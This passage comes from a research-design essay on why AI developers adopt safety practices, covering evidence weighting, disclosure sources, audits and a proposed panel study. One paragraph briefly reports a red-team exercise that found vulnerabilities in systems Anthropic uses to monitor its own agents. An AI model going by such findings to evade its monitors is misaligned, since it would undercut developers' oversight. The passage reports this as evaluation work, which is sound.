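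López and colleagues suggest counting the pieces of evidence on each side instead, and calculating a range under different assumptions about unseen evidence. For nine pieces against three, the range is 2.7 to 20.7. They would set the rival explanation aside only if the lower figure is above 1 and the higher one is at least 20. The example barely passes, and would fail if the search had been just over 1% more likely to find a piece favouring the main explanation than one favouring the rival.

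A search for AI developers' motives is surely biased, because companies publish flattering reasons and keep others private. Counting pieces of evidence can also mislead if they are not independent. Five newspaper articles that repeat one company statement should count as one piece. Even when the reasons for a decision are well traced, they tell us about only one company at one time, and Amazon's reasons may have differed from Meta's.

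### Where the data would come from

Public documents are the easiest source. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, and gave a zero when they found too little evidence that a company had kept a promise. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may protect their weights well but not say how, to avoid helping thieves. Researchers should therefore record "unknown" separately from "no". Otherwise, when a law requires disclosure, practices that companies already had will seem to result from the law.

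The choice of documents can change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind has published much more safety research than Meta, so the two ratings could lead to different conclusions about whether firms that publish more safety research tend to have better safety practices.

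Developers also revise their documents. *Silent Revision* (2026) is about measuring undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. Researchers who rely on the current version of a website may misdate a promise or miss one that was removed, so they should save dated copies from the start of the study.

A firm's practice can differ from its published policy. Stelling and colleagues describe how xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version left them out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft thresholds on cybersecurity. A researcher who coded only the final framework would credit xAI for the promise and miss both the missing model card and the dropped thresholds.

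Disclosures required by law might narrow this gap. SB 53 requires developers to summarize every quarter their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the EU's code asks them to describe how a model has been used. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what information about internal use developers must include or make public. They propose a list of disclosures, such as the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. A figure like that, reported in the same form every quarter, would suit a panel much better than a page of prose. If the reports are confidential, a regulator could still release yes-or-no answers for each developer.

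Interviews and staff surveys can reveal what documents leave out. Asking for dated facts is probably better than asking for reasons. Useful facts include when someone first proposed the practice, who objected, what it was expected to cost and whether a customer had asked for it. Several people in different departments should answer, since a safety researcher and a sales manager will remember different parts of the decision. Former employees may speak more freely, but some left because they disagreed with the company. Anonymity is also harder to protect than in a large survey, because a description such as "a security manager at a developer with defence contracts" may fit only one person. Interviewing ten employees at each of twelve developers still gives a sample of only twelve developers.

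Auditors could see more than firms make public. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. They want auditors to be able to read governance records and interview staff. An auditor doing this could easily note when a company first discussed each practice and the recorded reason for it.

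The most direct way to study a practice is to test it. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, whereas a questionnaire would have recorded only that Anthropic monitors its agents.

### A study that researchers could run

A workable study would combine a panel with process tracing. The panel would track each practice at each developer every quarter, starting in early 2023, before developers published the first frameworks. Ten practices would be enough, and they should include some that laws require and some that they don't. Examples are publishing a framework, reporting incidents, hiring outside evaluators, monitoring internal agents and having a human review changes to the training process.

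The comparison can include 20 companies. Besides the twelve developers with frameworks, Stelling and colleagues name six that promised one but did not publish it, and two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that did neither. Some of the 20 are well behind the frontier, so the researcher should repeat the analysis using only companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, which is how Brundage and colleagues define the frontier.

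Coders would give each practice one of five codes:

- unknown;
- evidence that the developer does not do it;
- a promise to do it;
- evidence from the developer that it does it;
- confirmation by an outsider.

The last two count as adoption. Two people should code every case independently, without knowing which practices the law required at the time. López and colleagues used a stricter version of this for published case studies. One AI agent read the original researcher's explanation charitably, another read it sceptically, and an observation counted only if both agreed on it.

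Such a study could detect only large effects. Suppose laws cover 12 of the 20 companies, about half of all practices are in place, and ρ is 0.5. Comparing the covered companies with the other eight would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 47 percentage points or more. Comparing five required practices with five others inside each company reduces this to about 29 points. Both figures assume that the companies don't copy each other. The effects of existing regulation in the newest German survey were mostly between 2 and 5 points. This study would miss effects of that size, so a result of "no significant effect" would mean very little.

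The researcher should publish the predictions before collecting the outcomes, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. The table gives one set.

| Driver | How to measure it | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Whether a law in force, or one already passed, requires this practice from this developer | After legislators pass the law, required practices spread faster than others at covered developers | Required and other practices spread equally fast, or the gap is as large at developers the law doesn't cover |
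| Customer demand | Contracts and tenders that ask for the practice, and the share of sales to buyers who ask | Developers adopt soon after buyers ask, starting with those that sell most to such buyers | Developers without such buyers adopt just as early, or adoption usually comes before the first request |
| In-house research | Papers and staff devoted to this practice at least a year earlier, with general AI research counted separately | Developers with such research adopt this practice earlier than others | Research usually starts after adoption, or general AI research predicts adoption just as well |

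Companies copying each other could produce some of the results in the last column even if the driver matters. For example, developers outside a law may be imitating those it covers if they adopt a practice as often, but always a few months later. The researcher should record when each company's rivals announced the practice, and decide in advance how long a delay would count as imitation. The researcher should also record the dates of incidents, because a break-in can lead to a new practice just as a law takes effect.

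For the process tracing, the researcher could pick about eight decisions at random from the panel. The sample should include some in which a developer rejected or abandoned a practice, because the best-known cases are mostly adoptions that companies wanted to publicize. For each decision, the researcher would write down the rival explanations and the likelihoods before starting the interviews.

A regulator could make the study much stronger by using a lottery. If it plans to inspect all ten practices at every developer over two years, it could randomly choose which five to inspect at each developer in the first year. Researchers would compare the practices inspected early with the rest, at the same companies and under the same managers. Each developer would have 252 possible sets of five, so even a dozen firms would provide more than enough permutations. Because the practices were chosen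 at random, differences between large and small developers could no longer explain the result. Developers might still improve all ten if they didn't know which would be inspected first, so the regulator should tell them the order in advance.
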